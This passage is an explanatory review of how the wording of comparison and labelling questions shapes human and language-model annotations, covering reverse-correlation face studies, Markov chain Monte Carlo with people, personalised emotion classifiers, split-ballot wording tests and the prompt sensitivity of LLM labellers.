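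In the Bradley–Terry model, randomly reversing some choices can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20. If 30 per cent of the choices are reversed at random, A keeps 70 per cent of its own choices and gains 30 per cent of B's, which leaves it with 66 per cent. The gap falls to 0.66, but accuracy need not change, because it depends only on which answer has the higher score, and that is still A.

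Random reversals are a mild test, though, because they affect A and B alike. Wu also found that reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30 per cent with the largest. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and choices were also most likely to conflict in close pairs. If one way of asking pushes raters towards the longer or more confident answer in those pairs, the errors will all favour that kind of answer, and a larger dataset will only strengthen the reward model's preference for it.

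## What do generative procedures produce when people steer them by comparison?

Some procedures build pictures, colours or sounds directly from raters' choices, without a reward model. Psychologists use them to find out how people imagine a dog or a scientist, and the result can depend on whether the question names one category or two.

### How reverse correlation builds a face

Reverse correlation starts with a base face, usually an average of many photographs. A program lays random noise over it, a pattern of light and dark patches that might make the mouth look wider or the brow lower. It also makes a second picture with the noise inverted, so that light patches become dark and dark patches become light. The rater sees the two pictures side by side and picks the one that looks more like, say, a pirate.

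After several hundred pairs, the program averages the noise from the chosen pictures. Patches that made no difference to the rater mostly cancel out, because the rater picked the lighter and darker versions about equally often. This leaves the patches that affected the choices. The program lays the average over the base face to produce a classification image, which shows the features that drove the choices.

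Early versions of the method showed raters only noise and typically needed thousands of choices from each person. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) report in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* that adding a base face cut this to several hundred. However, the base face shows through in every result, even if raters don't imagine its features.

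### One category or two

In another form of the task, the rater sees or hears one noisy item at a time and sorts it into category A or category B. This is a label choice, and the program turns the answers into images by subtraction:

image of A = mean noise(A answers) − mean noise(B answers)

image of B = mean noise(B answers) − mean noise(A answers)

The image of B is therefore the exact negative of the image of A. Wherever one is lighter than the base face, the other is darker by the same amount. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it would happen even if raters thought As and Bs looked almost alike.

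Suppose instead that one group picks the picture in each pair that looks more like an A, and a separate group picks the one that looks more like a B. The program averages each group's choices separately, so the two resulting images need not be opposites. Each image still has an exact negative, which is the average of the pictures that group rejected. But the negative of the A image shows what raters found less like an A, which may not look like a B.

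A simple model shows how this affects shared features. Suppose raters judge resemblance by adding up features, each with a fixed weight, and the noise varies every feature independently and by the same amount. With enough choices, the average of the chosen noise is then proportional to the raters' weights. Raters asked about one category use that category's weights, while raters who sort faces into A or B use A's weights minus B's. The next table applies this to invented weights for pirates and sailors. A positive number means more of the feature than the base face has.

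| Feature | Pirate, asked alone | Sailor, asked alone | Pirate, from sorting | Sailor, from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathered skin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Beard | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Smile | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

These raters think sailors are more weathered and more bearded than the base face. But when they sort faces as sailors or pirates, the resulting sailor has ordinary skin and less beard than the base face, because they think pirates are just as weathered and even more bearded. Asking which of two pictures looks more like a sailor than a pirate would have the same effect.

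Separate images also give the researcher more options. The researcher can subtract one from the other to estimate how the categories differ, after adjusting for the stronger image that more consistent choices produce. The researcher cannot recover the separate images from the sorting result, because infinitely many pairs of weights have the same difference.

Sometimes the difference between two sounds is what a researcher wants. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues used in speech perception*, Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) studied how listeners tell "b" from "d". Three men each heard 10,000 recordings of "aba" or "ada" buried in noise and pressed a button to say which it was. The researchers looked for the moments and pitches at which noise pushed the listeners towards one answer. They used a statistical model instead of plain subtraction,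 because subtraction tends to give very noisy images when there are many points to estimate. The main cue was a brief glide in one of the voice's resonant frequencies, as earlier work had suggested. The method cancels features that the two recordings share, such as the opening "a", so it suits this purpose but would be a poor way to find out what "aba" sounds like.

### Immigrants and citizens

In *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens in the United States*, Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024) showed 400 pairs of noisy faces to each of 217 students at a Californian university and asked each student one of two questions. About half chose the face in each pair that looked more like an immigrant, and the rest chose the one that looked more like a "natural-born U.S. citizen". The base face was an average of White men with neutral expressions. The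 researchers made one classification image per student, 107 of immigrants and 110 of citizens.

They then showed these images to 290 online workers who didn't know what the images represented. Each worker either rated their competence, rated their trustworthiness, or picked a race or ethnicity for them from a list of five.

| Judgement | Citizen images | Immigrant images |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, from 1 to 7 | 4.49 | 4.16 |
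| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 3.81 | 3.52 |
| White | 68% | 57% |
| Latinx | 16% | 20% |
| African American | 4% | 8% |
| Asian | 6% | 9% |
| Native American | 5% | 7% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for "Asian", which narrowly missed the usual threshold. In a second test, raters saw each image for 150 milliseconds before an unrelated drawing of a face. They called the drawing competent 59 per cent of the time after an immigrant image and 60 per cent after a citizen image. For trustworthiness, the figures were 50 and 52 per cent. Both differences were tiny but statistically significant.

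The students' own backgrounds and attitudes explained little of this. Only 12 per cent of them were White, yet their citizen images looked White more often than their immigrant images did. They also reported warm feelings towards immigrants, averaging about 79 on a scale from 0 to 99.

Workers most often called both the immigrant and the citizen images White. Asking about each group separately allows the images to share features, but the most likely reason here is that the base face was White. The workers never judged the base face on its own, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of image differ from it in the same direction or in opposite directions.

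The wording may also have suggested a comparison group without naming it. Hutchings and colleagues wrote "natural-born" because immigrants can become citizens, but the phrase defines a citizen partly by contrast with an immigrant. Students who noticed this may have looked for a face unlike an immigrant's, much as a rater judging huskies might think of malamutes without being prompted.

### Scientists, heroes and a "person"

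Shakil, Siddiqui and Rutherford (2025), in *Picture a scientist*, added a more general category for comparison. Twenty Canadian undergraduates completed four blocks of 300 pairs in random order, choosing the face that looked like a scientist, a hero, a genius or simply a person. The base face was an average of the faces of 15 men and 15 women from four ethnic groups. The researchers combined the students' choices into one image per category, and 251 online workers rated the images.

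The workers rated the scientist as more White than the other three. They rated the scientist, the hero and the genius as more male and less female than the person. In their discussion, Shakil and colleagues describe the scientist as more male than all the other images, but the tests they report support this only for the comparison with the person. The scientist also had the lowest average rating on 18 of 19 traits, including warmth, humour and, surprisingly, brilliance. Shakil and colleagues suggest that distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic contributed. A simpler possibility is that the picture happened to look stern or dull, so workers rated it lower on nearly every trait.

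The "person" image lets a researcher compare a scientist with people in general, not just with the base face the program used. But it isn't neutral either. Sixteen of the 20 students were not men, and the researchers note that women may picture a typical person as more feminine. Scientists could therefore look more male partly because the "person" image looks more female.

Having the same students do all four blocks may also have led them to contrast the categories. Somebody who had just spent 300 trials looking for heroes could easily start looking for scientists unlike heroes. The random order spreads this effect across the categories but does not remove it. Testing a new group of students on only the scientist question would show how large the effect was.

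Neither study included a version that named two categories in one question, so neither measured the effect of doing so. The model with pirates and sailors predicts that features common to both categories would disappear. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students to the two kinds of question.

### False positives from group images

Shakil and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the scientist study. When researchers merge everybody's choices into one image per category and ask new people to rate these images, they can find differences that don't exist, because the many raters all judge the same few pictures.

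When workers rate averaged group images, a chance difference between the groups can look like a real one. For example, suppose two groups of 20 people imagine exactly the same face, but their individual images vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in how trustworthy they look. If an averaged image looks as trustworthy as its members do on average, the two group images will typically differ by about 0.16 points. Now suppose 250 workers rate both images, and the difference between each worker's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1. Their average difference is precise to about 0.06 points, so the usual test would give a significant result about 47 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With 1,000 workers, this rises to about 70 per cent, because extra workers measure the chance difference more precisely but do not reduce it.

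Shakil and colleagues respond that the confidence intervals for their effect sizes exclude zero. That doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals describe variation among the workers who rated the four pictures, not how different the pictures would have been with another 20 students. For this reason, Hutchings and colleagues had workers rate every student's image instead of group images, and their analysis allowed for variation among images as well as among workers.

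Group images can also hide disagreement. Albohn and colleagues asked 99 people to judge 120 photographs of faces. Shared opinions explained about 60 per cent of the reliable variation in judgements of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4 per cent for trustworthiness. An average "trustworthy" face could therefore be one that few people would have chosen.

### Choices that generate the next picture

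In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths introduced, each comparison depends on the rater's previous choice, whereas in reverse correlation the program can prepare all the noisy pictures in advance. The program makes a randomly changed copy of the current picture, the rater picks whichever of the two looks more like a dog, and the chosen picture becomes the current one.

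The program records the current picture after every choice. The aim is for this record to contain each picture in proportion to p(item | dog), so that typical dogs appear often and unusual dogs occasionally. That happens if raters follow the Barker rule, which is Luce's rule for two items:

P(choose new) = p(new | dog) ÷ [p(new | dog) + p(current | dog)]

Suppose picture X is three times as common among dogs as picture Y. The rater switches three quarters of the time when the program proposes X in place of Y, and one quarter of the time when it proposes Y in place of X. If the program is equally likely to propose either picture from the other, then once the chain spends three times as long on X as on Y, it moves from X to Y as often as from Y to X, and the proportions stay there.

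People don't have to follow the rule exactly. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative account, which assumes that people pick the item that matches better, with some random error in their judgement. The chain then samples p(item | dog) raised to a power, and the power is higher when people choose more consistently. If dogs vary along one measurement with a variance of 1, a power of 2 produces pictures with a variance of 0.5. The centre stays the same, but the spread of the pictures depends on both how consistent the raters are and how varied they think dogs are.

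### What a chain samples when the question names a rival

In the original version, raters learned that one of the two items came from the target category and the other from an unknown category. The theory assumed that raters would treat both items as equally likely to come from the unknown category, so that category would not affect which item they chose.

Naming the other category removes that assumption. Suppose raters know that one picture shows an A and the other a B, and they have to say which is the A. For pictures x₁ and x₂, Bayes' rule gives:

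P(x₁ is the A) = p(x₁ | A) × p(x₂ | B) ÷ [p(x₁ | A) × p(x₂ | B) + p(x₂ | A) × p(x₁ | B)]

Dividing everything by p(x₁ | B) × p(x₂ | B) gives the Barker rule again, but with a different strength for each picture:

P(x₁ is the A) = r(x₁) ÷ [r(x₁) + r(x₂)], where r(x) = p(x | A) ÷ p(x | B)

The chain now samples pictures in proportion to r(x), so it favours pictures that are much more common among As than among Bs, even if they are rare among As.

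In the earlier two-category example, where A is centred on 0 and B on 2, r(x) is e^(2 − 2x), which keeps growing as x falls. Wherever the chain is, raters accept 88 per cent of one-unit steps away from B and 12 per cent of one-unit steps towards it. By contrast, raters who judge resemblance to A accept only 8 per cent of steps from −2 out to −3 and 82 per cent of steps from −2 back to −1, which keeps the chain near A's centre.

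A chain that samples r(x) does not settle unless something limits it, and in practice the program limits the range of pictures. The table shows the long-run result if x can vary only from −4 to 4. The last row shows the result if raters instead take the question to be how certain they are that each picture is an A and not a B, and choose in proportion to that certainty.

| What the choices follow | Average x | Share of pictures below −2 |
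|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to A | 0 | 2% |
| How much more common the picture is among As than Bs | −3.5 | 98% |
| Certainty that the picture is an A and not a B | −1.4 | 40% |

Certainty is close to 100 per cent everywhere below x = −1, so a chain that follows it moves freely throughout that region instead of collecting at the edge. Neither chain with a named rival represents category A well.

If the lower limit were −10 instead of −4, the average for resemblance would stay at 0, but the average for r(x) would move to about −9.5. With r(x), the experimenter's choice of range would therefore determine what an A looked like.

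The drift depends on the comparison category, B. If B is wider, with a variance of 4, the chain settles into a normal distribution centred on −2/3 with a variance of 4/3, which is fairly close to the distribution of A but not the same. Real raters might also stop following r(x) when the pictures become too strange. Someone asked which of two barely animal-like shapes is "more like a dog than a cat" may just pick the more dog-like one.

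### Moving a slider

A choice between two pictures gives the program very little information. Harrison and colleagues introduced Gibbs Sampling with People, in which raters use a slider to change one feature of the item at a time. To find the colour of lavender, one rater might adjust the hue until the colour best matches the word, the next might adjust how vivid it is, and the next how light it is, before the cycle starts again. If the probability of stopping at each position follows Luce's rule, with all the positions on the slider as options, the record again reflects p(item | category) raised to a power.

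The researchers compared the methods on eight words, including "chocolate", "grass" and "lavender". For each word, they ran five 30-step chains using choices between two colours and five using sliders. A third set of chains averaged ten people's slider positions at every step. When 322 new people rated how well the colours matched the words, the slider colours scored higher than those from the pairwise choices, and the averaged slider colours scored highest. The chains of choices sometimes produced badly wrong colours, such as blue for "lemon". They still did worse than the slider chains when the researchers allowed for the extra time that sliders take, varied the size of the random changes or averaged ten people's choices.

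One follow-up, with 190 participants, varied the question, asking which colour was most likely to come from the category, which best matched the word or which was most typical of the category, with equivalent instructions for the slider. Harrison and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the resulting colours and concluded that any effects of wording were probably small in practice. They inspected plots but did not have anyone rate these colours, so they could have missed a modest difference. The result suggests that researchers can word a resemblance question in several ways without much effect on the colours. However, all three questions named a single category, so the follow-up did not test what happens when the question also names a rival category.

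A slider would probably not prevent the drift, since the same algebra applies. If the rater is trying to make an item "more like an A than a B", the best position in the two-category example is the end of the slider. The rater can reach it in one move, whereas a chain of choices might take many.

In another experiment, participants altered recordings of speech until the speaker sounded angry, happy or sad. Each question named only one emotion, but the final test compared all three. New listeners rated the results for every emotion, and the researchers subtracted the ratings for the two wrong emotions from the rating for the right one. This score rose by about 0.9 points on a four-point scale. It is a sensible way to check that listeners can tell the emotions apart, but a recording meant to sound happy could score higher by sounding less sad, without sounding any happier.

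A language model can also make the choices. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024), GPT-4, a model from 2023, either chose between numerical colour codes or filled in a number missing from one. Chains of choices came closest to the human colours for four of six objects, whereas people had done better with the slider. The best procedure may depend on whether people or a model make the judgements. Even the chains of choices were far from the human results, with distances of 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

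### Chains inside an image generator

Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, ran chains of choices inside image generators because random changes to individual pixels rarely turn one recognisable photograph into another. A generator converts a short list of numbers into a picture, so a small change to the numbers might turn a head or open a mouth. Each step in the chain changes the numbers, and the rater sees only the resulting pictures.

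In the first experiment, 50 people made about 3,200 choices between generated faces for the categories "male", "female", "happy" and "sad". For comparison, the researchers produced classification images from the same number of choices between unrelated random faces. The average "happy" face from the chains had a full smile, while the one from the classification images barely showed any teeth. Thirty new people strongly preferred the averages from the chains, even after the researchers doubled the number of choices behind the classification images.

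The second experiment used a generator trained on ImageNet's photographs, with ten categories in two sets of five. It collected 41,600 choices from 650 people. To test whether the results were useful, Peterson and colleagues used them to classify about 500 real photographs per category from Flickr. One method assigned each photograph to the category with the closest average. The other estimated how densely each category's samples clustered around the photograph. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

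| Categories | Chains, closest average | Chains, density | Classification images, closest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, fire hydrant, car, person, television | 42% | 35% | 26% |
| Bird, body of water, fish, flower, landscape | 37% | 38% | 30% |

The chains did better overall, but not for every category. When photographs were classified by the closest average, the chains identified 77 per cent of those showing people but only 1 per cent of those showing fish. The pictures also depended on what the generator had learned to draw, so a poor picture of a fish could reflect the generator's limits as much as the raters' ideas.

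At each step in these chains, participants chose the better example of one category. A classifier can still compare categories later, because Bayes' rule can combine separate estimates of p(item | category) for any list of labels. A chain based on choosing the better example of "fish rather than bird" would help only with that comparison. However, each participant worked on several categories in turn, so some contrast between them may have influenced their answers.

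The numbers that control an image generator also need limits. In the ImageNet experiment, a proposal that went past one end of the range reappeared at the other end. This keeps the random changes symmetrical, as the method requires, but it wouldn't stop a chain with a named rival from collecting at the edge, because proposals that reappeared at the far end would look more like the rival and raters would mostly reject them.

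Harrison and colleagues used their slider method with a generator of realistic faces and found that people could quickly produce faces that others rated as "serious", "trustworthy" or "intelligent". They warn against using such pictures as training data unless the purpose is explicitly to study stereotypes. If raters associate glasses with intelligence, the procedure will produce "intelligent" faces with glasses, and a classifier trained on them could learn the association as a fact about people. The generator also adds biases. For example, white faces were common in the results, which the researchers traced partly to the photographs used to train the generator.

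### PriorProbe

Classifiers usually learn from many people's answers, although individuals read ambiguous faces differently. In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) used chains of choices to adapt a facial expression classifier to one person at a time.

Their procedure alternates between two kinds of question. In one, the rater sees an emotion word and picks which of two generated faces represents it better. These choices show what the rater thinks an angry face, for example, looks like, p(face | emotion). In the other, the rater sees the chosen face and picks which of two emotion words describes it better, which shows how they interpret a given face, p(emotion | face). The alternating choices form a chain that samples faces and emotions together. How often each emotion appears in the chain reveals the rater's prior, or how readily they expect that emotion before they see any face.

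An existing classifier, ResEmoteNet, proposes the faces and words so that fewer questions are wasted on implausible options. This makes some emotions appear more often than they should, so the researchers correct for it by dividing each sample's weight by the probability that ResEmoteNet gave the emotion. The correction can be unstable because one choice of an emotion given a probability of 1 per cent counts as much as 50 choices of an emotion given 50 per cent.

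The personalised classifier multiplies ResEmoteNet's probabilities by the person's prior. Suppose ResEmoteNet gives a face 0.24 for fear and 0.20 for surprise, and the person's priors are 0.10 and 0.20. The products are 0.024 and 0.040, so the prediction for this person changes from fear to surprise. But the network's probabilities already reflect how common each emotion was in its training data, so multiplying by a second prior partly counts each emotion's frequency twice.

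Fifty-five people answered 1,000 questions each, then labelled 65 photographs of celebrities from a list of seven emotions. The researchers had picked photographs for which the emotion classifier ResEmoteNet gave every emotion a probability below 25 per cent. ResEmoteNet alone predicted people's labels 23.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. Adding each person's own prior raised this to 37.1 per cent and improved predictions for 49 of the 55 people. Individual priors helped more than the group's average prior or the frequency of each emotion in two large datasets. On a standard set of 3,589 labelled faces, the personalised versions averaged 76.9 per cent accuracy, with no apparent loss compared with the original.

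The experiment shows that a person's earlier choices can predict how they will label ambiguous faces, but the procedure may not measure what people expect others to feel. Someone who just likes the word "neutral" would choose it often in both parts of the study, and the prior would improve predictions just as well. The calculation also relies on Luce's rule, which means assuming that a person's preference for "anger" over "disgust" would be the same if "frustration" were on the list. Yan and colleagues did not compare their method with a much shorter one, in which each person labels a few dozen faces from the list and the developer counts how often they use each word. If that worked equally well, the differences between people would lie mostly in how they use the labels, and the 1,000 questions would add little.

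## How can a wording effect be tested?

A test for wording effects can use the split-ballot design of Rugg's forbid/allow experiment, with model training added at the end. The experiment on tweets by Kern and colleagues included most of these steps:

1. Choose the items and set some aside for testing. Every version uses the same items, so a difference between versions can't come from one of them having harder pictures.
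2. Assign each rater at random to one version. Raters who see two versions may carry ideas from one question into the next.
3. Run one version twice, with separate groups of raters. The gap between these groups shows how much labels and models vary when the question stays the same.
4. Compare the labels, allowing for the fact that each rater supplied many of them.
5. Train the same kind of model on each version's labels, several times over with different random seeds.
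6. Score every model on the test labels from every version.

The fourth step matters because labels from one person tend to lean the same way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a label as a sum:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + rater's tendency + situational noise

Labels vary for reasons other than wording: a blurred photograph misleads almost everyone, a strict rater calls few tweets offensive, and a tired rater may give the same tweet two different labels. Using the same items in every version keeps their difficulty equal. Assigning raters to versions at random balances their tendencies on average, but one version can still get more strict raters by chance. A test that treated fifty labels from one strict rater as fifty independent opinions would therefore produce too many false positives. Researchers avoid this by clustering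 the errors by rater, which means estimating uncertainty from the variation between raters rather than between individual labels.

### How many raters are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference between 50 per cent "yes" labels in one version and 55 per cent in another. The usual formula for the number of independent labels per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

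Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. The value 0.84 sets the power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 labels per version.

If each rater supplies m labels, and two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the researcher multiplies this number by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The table assumes ρ = 0.05.

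| Labels per rater | Multiplier | Labels per version | Raters per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,260 | 227 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 17,100 | 86 |

Asking each rater for more labels helps less and less. Even if every rater labelled thousands of items, the experiment would still need about 78 raters per version. The correlation is a guess, and a pilot study should replace it with an estimate. If it were 0.10, an experiment with 50 labels per rater would need 185 raters per version instead of 108. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of raters needed in each case.

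This calculation covers only the labels, and a clear difference in labels may produce no measurable difference between models. A cheaper but rougher substitute for the duplicate version in step 3 is to draw raters at random from one version, with replacement, and retrain the model on each sample's labels.

### Reading the table of training and test versions

The last step produces a table with a row for each training version and a column for each test version. Here are two invented results for versions A and B, with accuracy scores.

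| Case | Training version | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learned different concepts | A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | B | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| One version has better labels | A | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| | B | 0.77 | 0.73 |

If a row is low throughout, models learned less from that version's labels, perhaps because its raters were careless. If a column is low throughout, that version's test labels are hard to predict. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how well models predict labels from their own version. Their home advantage is the average of the two diagonal scores minus the average of the other two. It is 0.05 in the upper case and zero in the lower one.

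In the lower case, the A models beat the B models by 0.03 on both A's and B's labels, so they have no home advantage, though a researcher who looked only at the A column might think they did. Kern and colleagues found differences between rows and columns but no advantage on the diagonal. For example, the models for offensive language scored lower on test labels from raters who had judged it in their second pass than on labels from raters who had judged it first, possibly because of fatigue.

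A home advantage can also come from the raters. If the same few strict people supply both the training and test labels for version A, a model can score well by learning their habits. Using different raters for the test items prevents this. Researchers should also compare the models' predictions item by item, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about which tweets are offensive.

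### Tests aimed at named alternatives

A researcher can test whether the named alternatives cause a difference by comparing versions of the task that differ only in those alternatives. One test replaces random alternatives with competing ones. For a photograph of a husky, one group could choose from "husky", "teapot" and "cloud", and another from "husky", "malamute" and "wolf". In the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, a swap like this cut agreement with the classifier by 21 percentage points. The researcher should fix the rule for choosing competing alternatives in advance, such as using the most common wrong answers from people who labelled the pictures in their own words.

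Adding a "none of these" option shows how many people were settling for a poor label. Suppose 60 per cent choose "husky" and 40 per cent "wolf", and 30 per cent choose "none of these" once it is added. If both labels lose the same fraction of their answers, as Luce's rule predicts, they fall to 42 and 28 per cent. If they fall to 55 and 15 per cent instead, most of the people who chose "wolf" probably never thought it a good description. A "tie" button serves the same purpose when raters compare two items.

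The most direct test puts the same question with and without a rival. Three groups could see the same pairs of photographs and answer one question each:

- "Which looks more like a husky?"
- "Which looks more like a husky than a wolf?"
- "Which looks more like a husky than a teapot?"

Some pairs should contain a typical husky and one that looks unusually unlike a wolf, because resemblance to a husky and contrast with a wolf should then favour different pictures. If naming the wolf matters, more people should choose the unusual husky in the second group than in the first. The teapot question controls for the effect of a longer, slightly odd sentence. Neither dog looks like a teapot, so mentioning a teapot should hardly affect the choice unless the phrasing itself confuses people.

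A change in wording can also change the number of options, which can affect the results on its own. Going from two labels to ten lowers chance agreement from 50 to 10 per cent, so a test comparing competing foils with random ones should use the same number of each. Adding "none of these" also adds an option, so a control group could get an irrelevant extra label instead.

The difficulty of the question is harder to hold constant. People may make more mistakes with a complicated question even if they understand the category in the same way. Showing each rater a few items twice helps to distinguish added difficulty from a change in what people are judging. If raters contradict themselves more often in one version, that version is probably harder. If they are equally consistent in both versions but their answers differ between versions, they are more likely to be judging different things.

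Fatigue is a problem when one version takes more work. Kern and colleagues' raters saw up to 50 screens in the one-screen version and up to 100 in the others. Researchers could remove most of the effect of fatigue by giving each rater the items in a different random order and comparing only the first ten labels from each person, but this would mean discarding data.

### Language models as raters

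Developers increasingly use language models to label data. This makes wording tests easier, because the same model can label the same items in every version without remembering its earlier answers. Reiter and colleagues tested seven models on Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets, keeping the definitions of hate speech and offensive language the same. They combined three features of the task to make 12 designs:

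| Feature | Variants |
|---|---|
| Order of the two judgements | Separate requests; together with offensive language first; together with hate speech first |
| Tweets per request | One; six |
| Confidence | Not requested; requested as a score from 0 to 100 per cent |

Each model labelled every tweet three times in each design. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. Agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.54. A developer who checked a model only by repeating the same design would therefore overestimate how stable its labels were.

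Sending models six tweets per request lowered the share they labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for their confidence raised it by 2.3 points, so a question meant to measure uncertainty about the labels also changed them. With six tweets per request, hate speech labels became more common in three models and less common in four, so a correction worked out for one model could make another's labels worse.

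To compare the sources of variation, Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of tweets given each label for all 252 combinations of model, design and run. They then split each share into parts:

share = overall average + model + design + combination of model and design + run

The combination term captures cases where the same design affects some models differently from others. The table gives the standard deviation from each source in percentage points. The task design row includes the combination term because choosing a design introduces both the design's own effect and its combination with the model. The sampling row gives the uncertainty a researcher would normally report for a sample of 3,000 tweets.

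| Source | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |
| Combined | 6.53 | 9.03 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares, because the variances of independent sources add up. For offensive language, a 95 per cent interval based on sampling alone would extend 1.5 points either side of the estimate. Including every source widens this to 12.8 points either side. The total variance is 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech.

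These factors depend on the number of tweets, so they sound more alarming than they should. With 300 tweets, sampling variance would be ten times larger and the factor for offensive language would be between 8 and 9, even though design and model would matter just as much. The standard deviations are more useful because they show that a researcher could label a million tweets with one design and still be several points away from what another reasonable design would have given.

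One weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models, also adds to the spread. The share of tweets it labelled offensive fell by 20 points when it received six at a time, while no other model's share changed by more than 6 points. It also had by far the lowest agreement with its own earlier runs. A developer who had already rejected this model would probably face less variation than the table shows.

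### Are language models more sensitive than people?

Reiter and colleagues compared these results with the human labels for the same tweets. The five human versions produced a standard deviation of 3.31 points for offensive language and 2.70 for hate speech. No human version asked for confidence, so the fairest comparison is with the six model designs that didn't ask for it either. In those designs, the models' standard deviations were 4.63 and 5.13 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones.

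Each human figure comes from about 180 people per version, whose individual reactions to the layout partly cancel out, while the models' figure includes each model's separate reactions. People and models also saw different versions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a language model is more easily swayed than a person. A fairer test would compare single models with single people, or pool the labels from many models.

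The comparison shows that results from people can't replace a test on the model. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points. In the models, asking about both with offensive language first raised that share by 2.7 points.

Reiter and colleagues also doubt that stated confidence can replace a comparison of designs, but their results are more encouraging than this doubt suggests. Confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement with another design by only 5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual human. It also helped to identify which tweets would change label, scoring between 0.68 and 0.93, depending on the model and the category, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could reasonably use low confidence to find tweets worth checking, but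 not to determine how far the overall share of offensive tweets might move, or in which direction.

Running the comparison is cheap. Labelling all 3,000 tweets three times, with one tweet per request and no confidence scores, cost $0.73 with GPT-4o-mini and $12.33 with GPT-5.4. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two designs, and more when the result depends on the exact share of items that receive a given label.

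### Twenty versions of one prompt

Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions fixed, so their experiment doesn't test the most obvious kind of wording effect. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts intended to mean the same thing, half formal and half conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B were given these prompts and sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer each question called for, such as a person, a number or a location.

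GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the best prompt and 54.6 per cent with the worst. Both prompts listed the same six answer types. The best prompt told the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer expected, while the worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39.2 to 75.6 per cent.

Accuracy needs a correct label, so Liu also measured how often two prompts produced the same label, whether right or wrong:

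agreement between two prompts = items given the same label by both ÷ all items

For GPT-4o mini, agreement averaged about 71 per cent. Liu then took the majority label from several prompts, and with ten prompts in each vote, agreement between votes rose to about 95 per cent. If the votes shared some of the 20 prompts, that overlap could explain part of the rise. Liu acknowledges that voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce.

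Results seemed much more stable on a different task, judging how true 1,200 political statements were on a six-grade scale. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the correct grade, where 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 with every prompt. Liu concludes that models' answers vary less when they can rely on factual knowledge, which would match the survey finding that wording changes answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

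The evidence for this is weak, because the closeness score counts nearby grades as partial agreement. If the grades are evenly spaced, a label of "true" and a label one grade lower still count as 80 per cent agreement. When Liu counted only identical grades, the agreement between two prompts was between 46 and 71 per cent, no better than for the sorting task. The models' average performance was stable, but many individual labels changed with the prompt, so a classifier trained on them would receive different data from each prompt.

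### Checking whether raters have a settled view

Human labels can vary because raters have no settled opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before they train reward models on people's answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from the responses of people who have no view, who form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, or who misread the task.

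In these checks, the same person judges the same thing more than once. The repeated item can be identical, appear in a different order, or be reworded without changing its meaning. For reworded items, a rater's consistency is the share of pairs that get the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores within 15 points of each other count as the same.

In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone had changed their rating of an identical item by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as having no real preference behind them. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, we can't use this result to estimate how common ratings without a real preference are.

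To study wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent.

| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | Raters who moved by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
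| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
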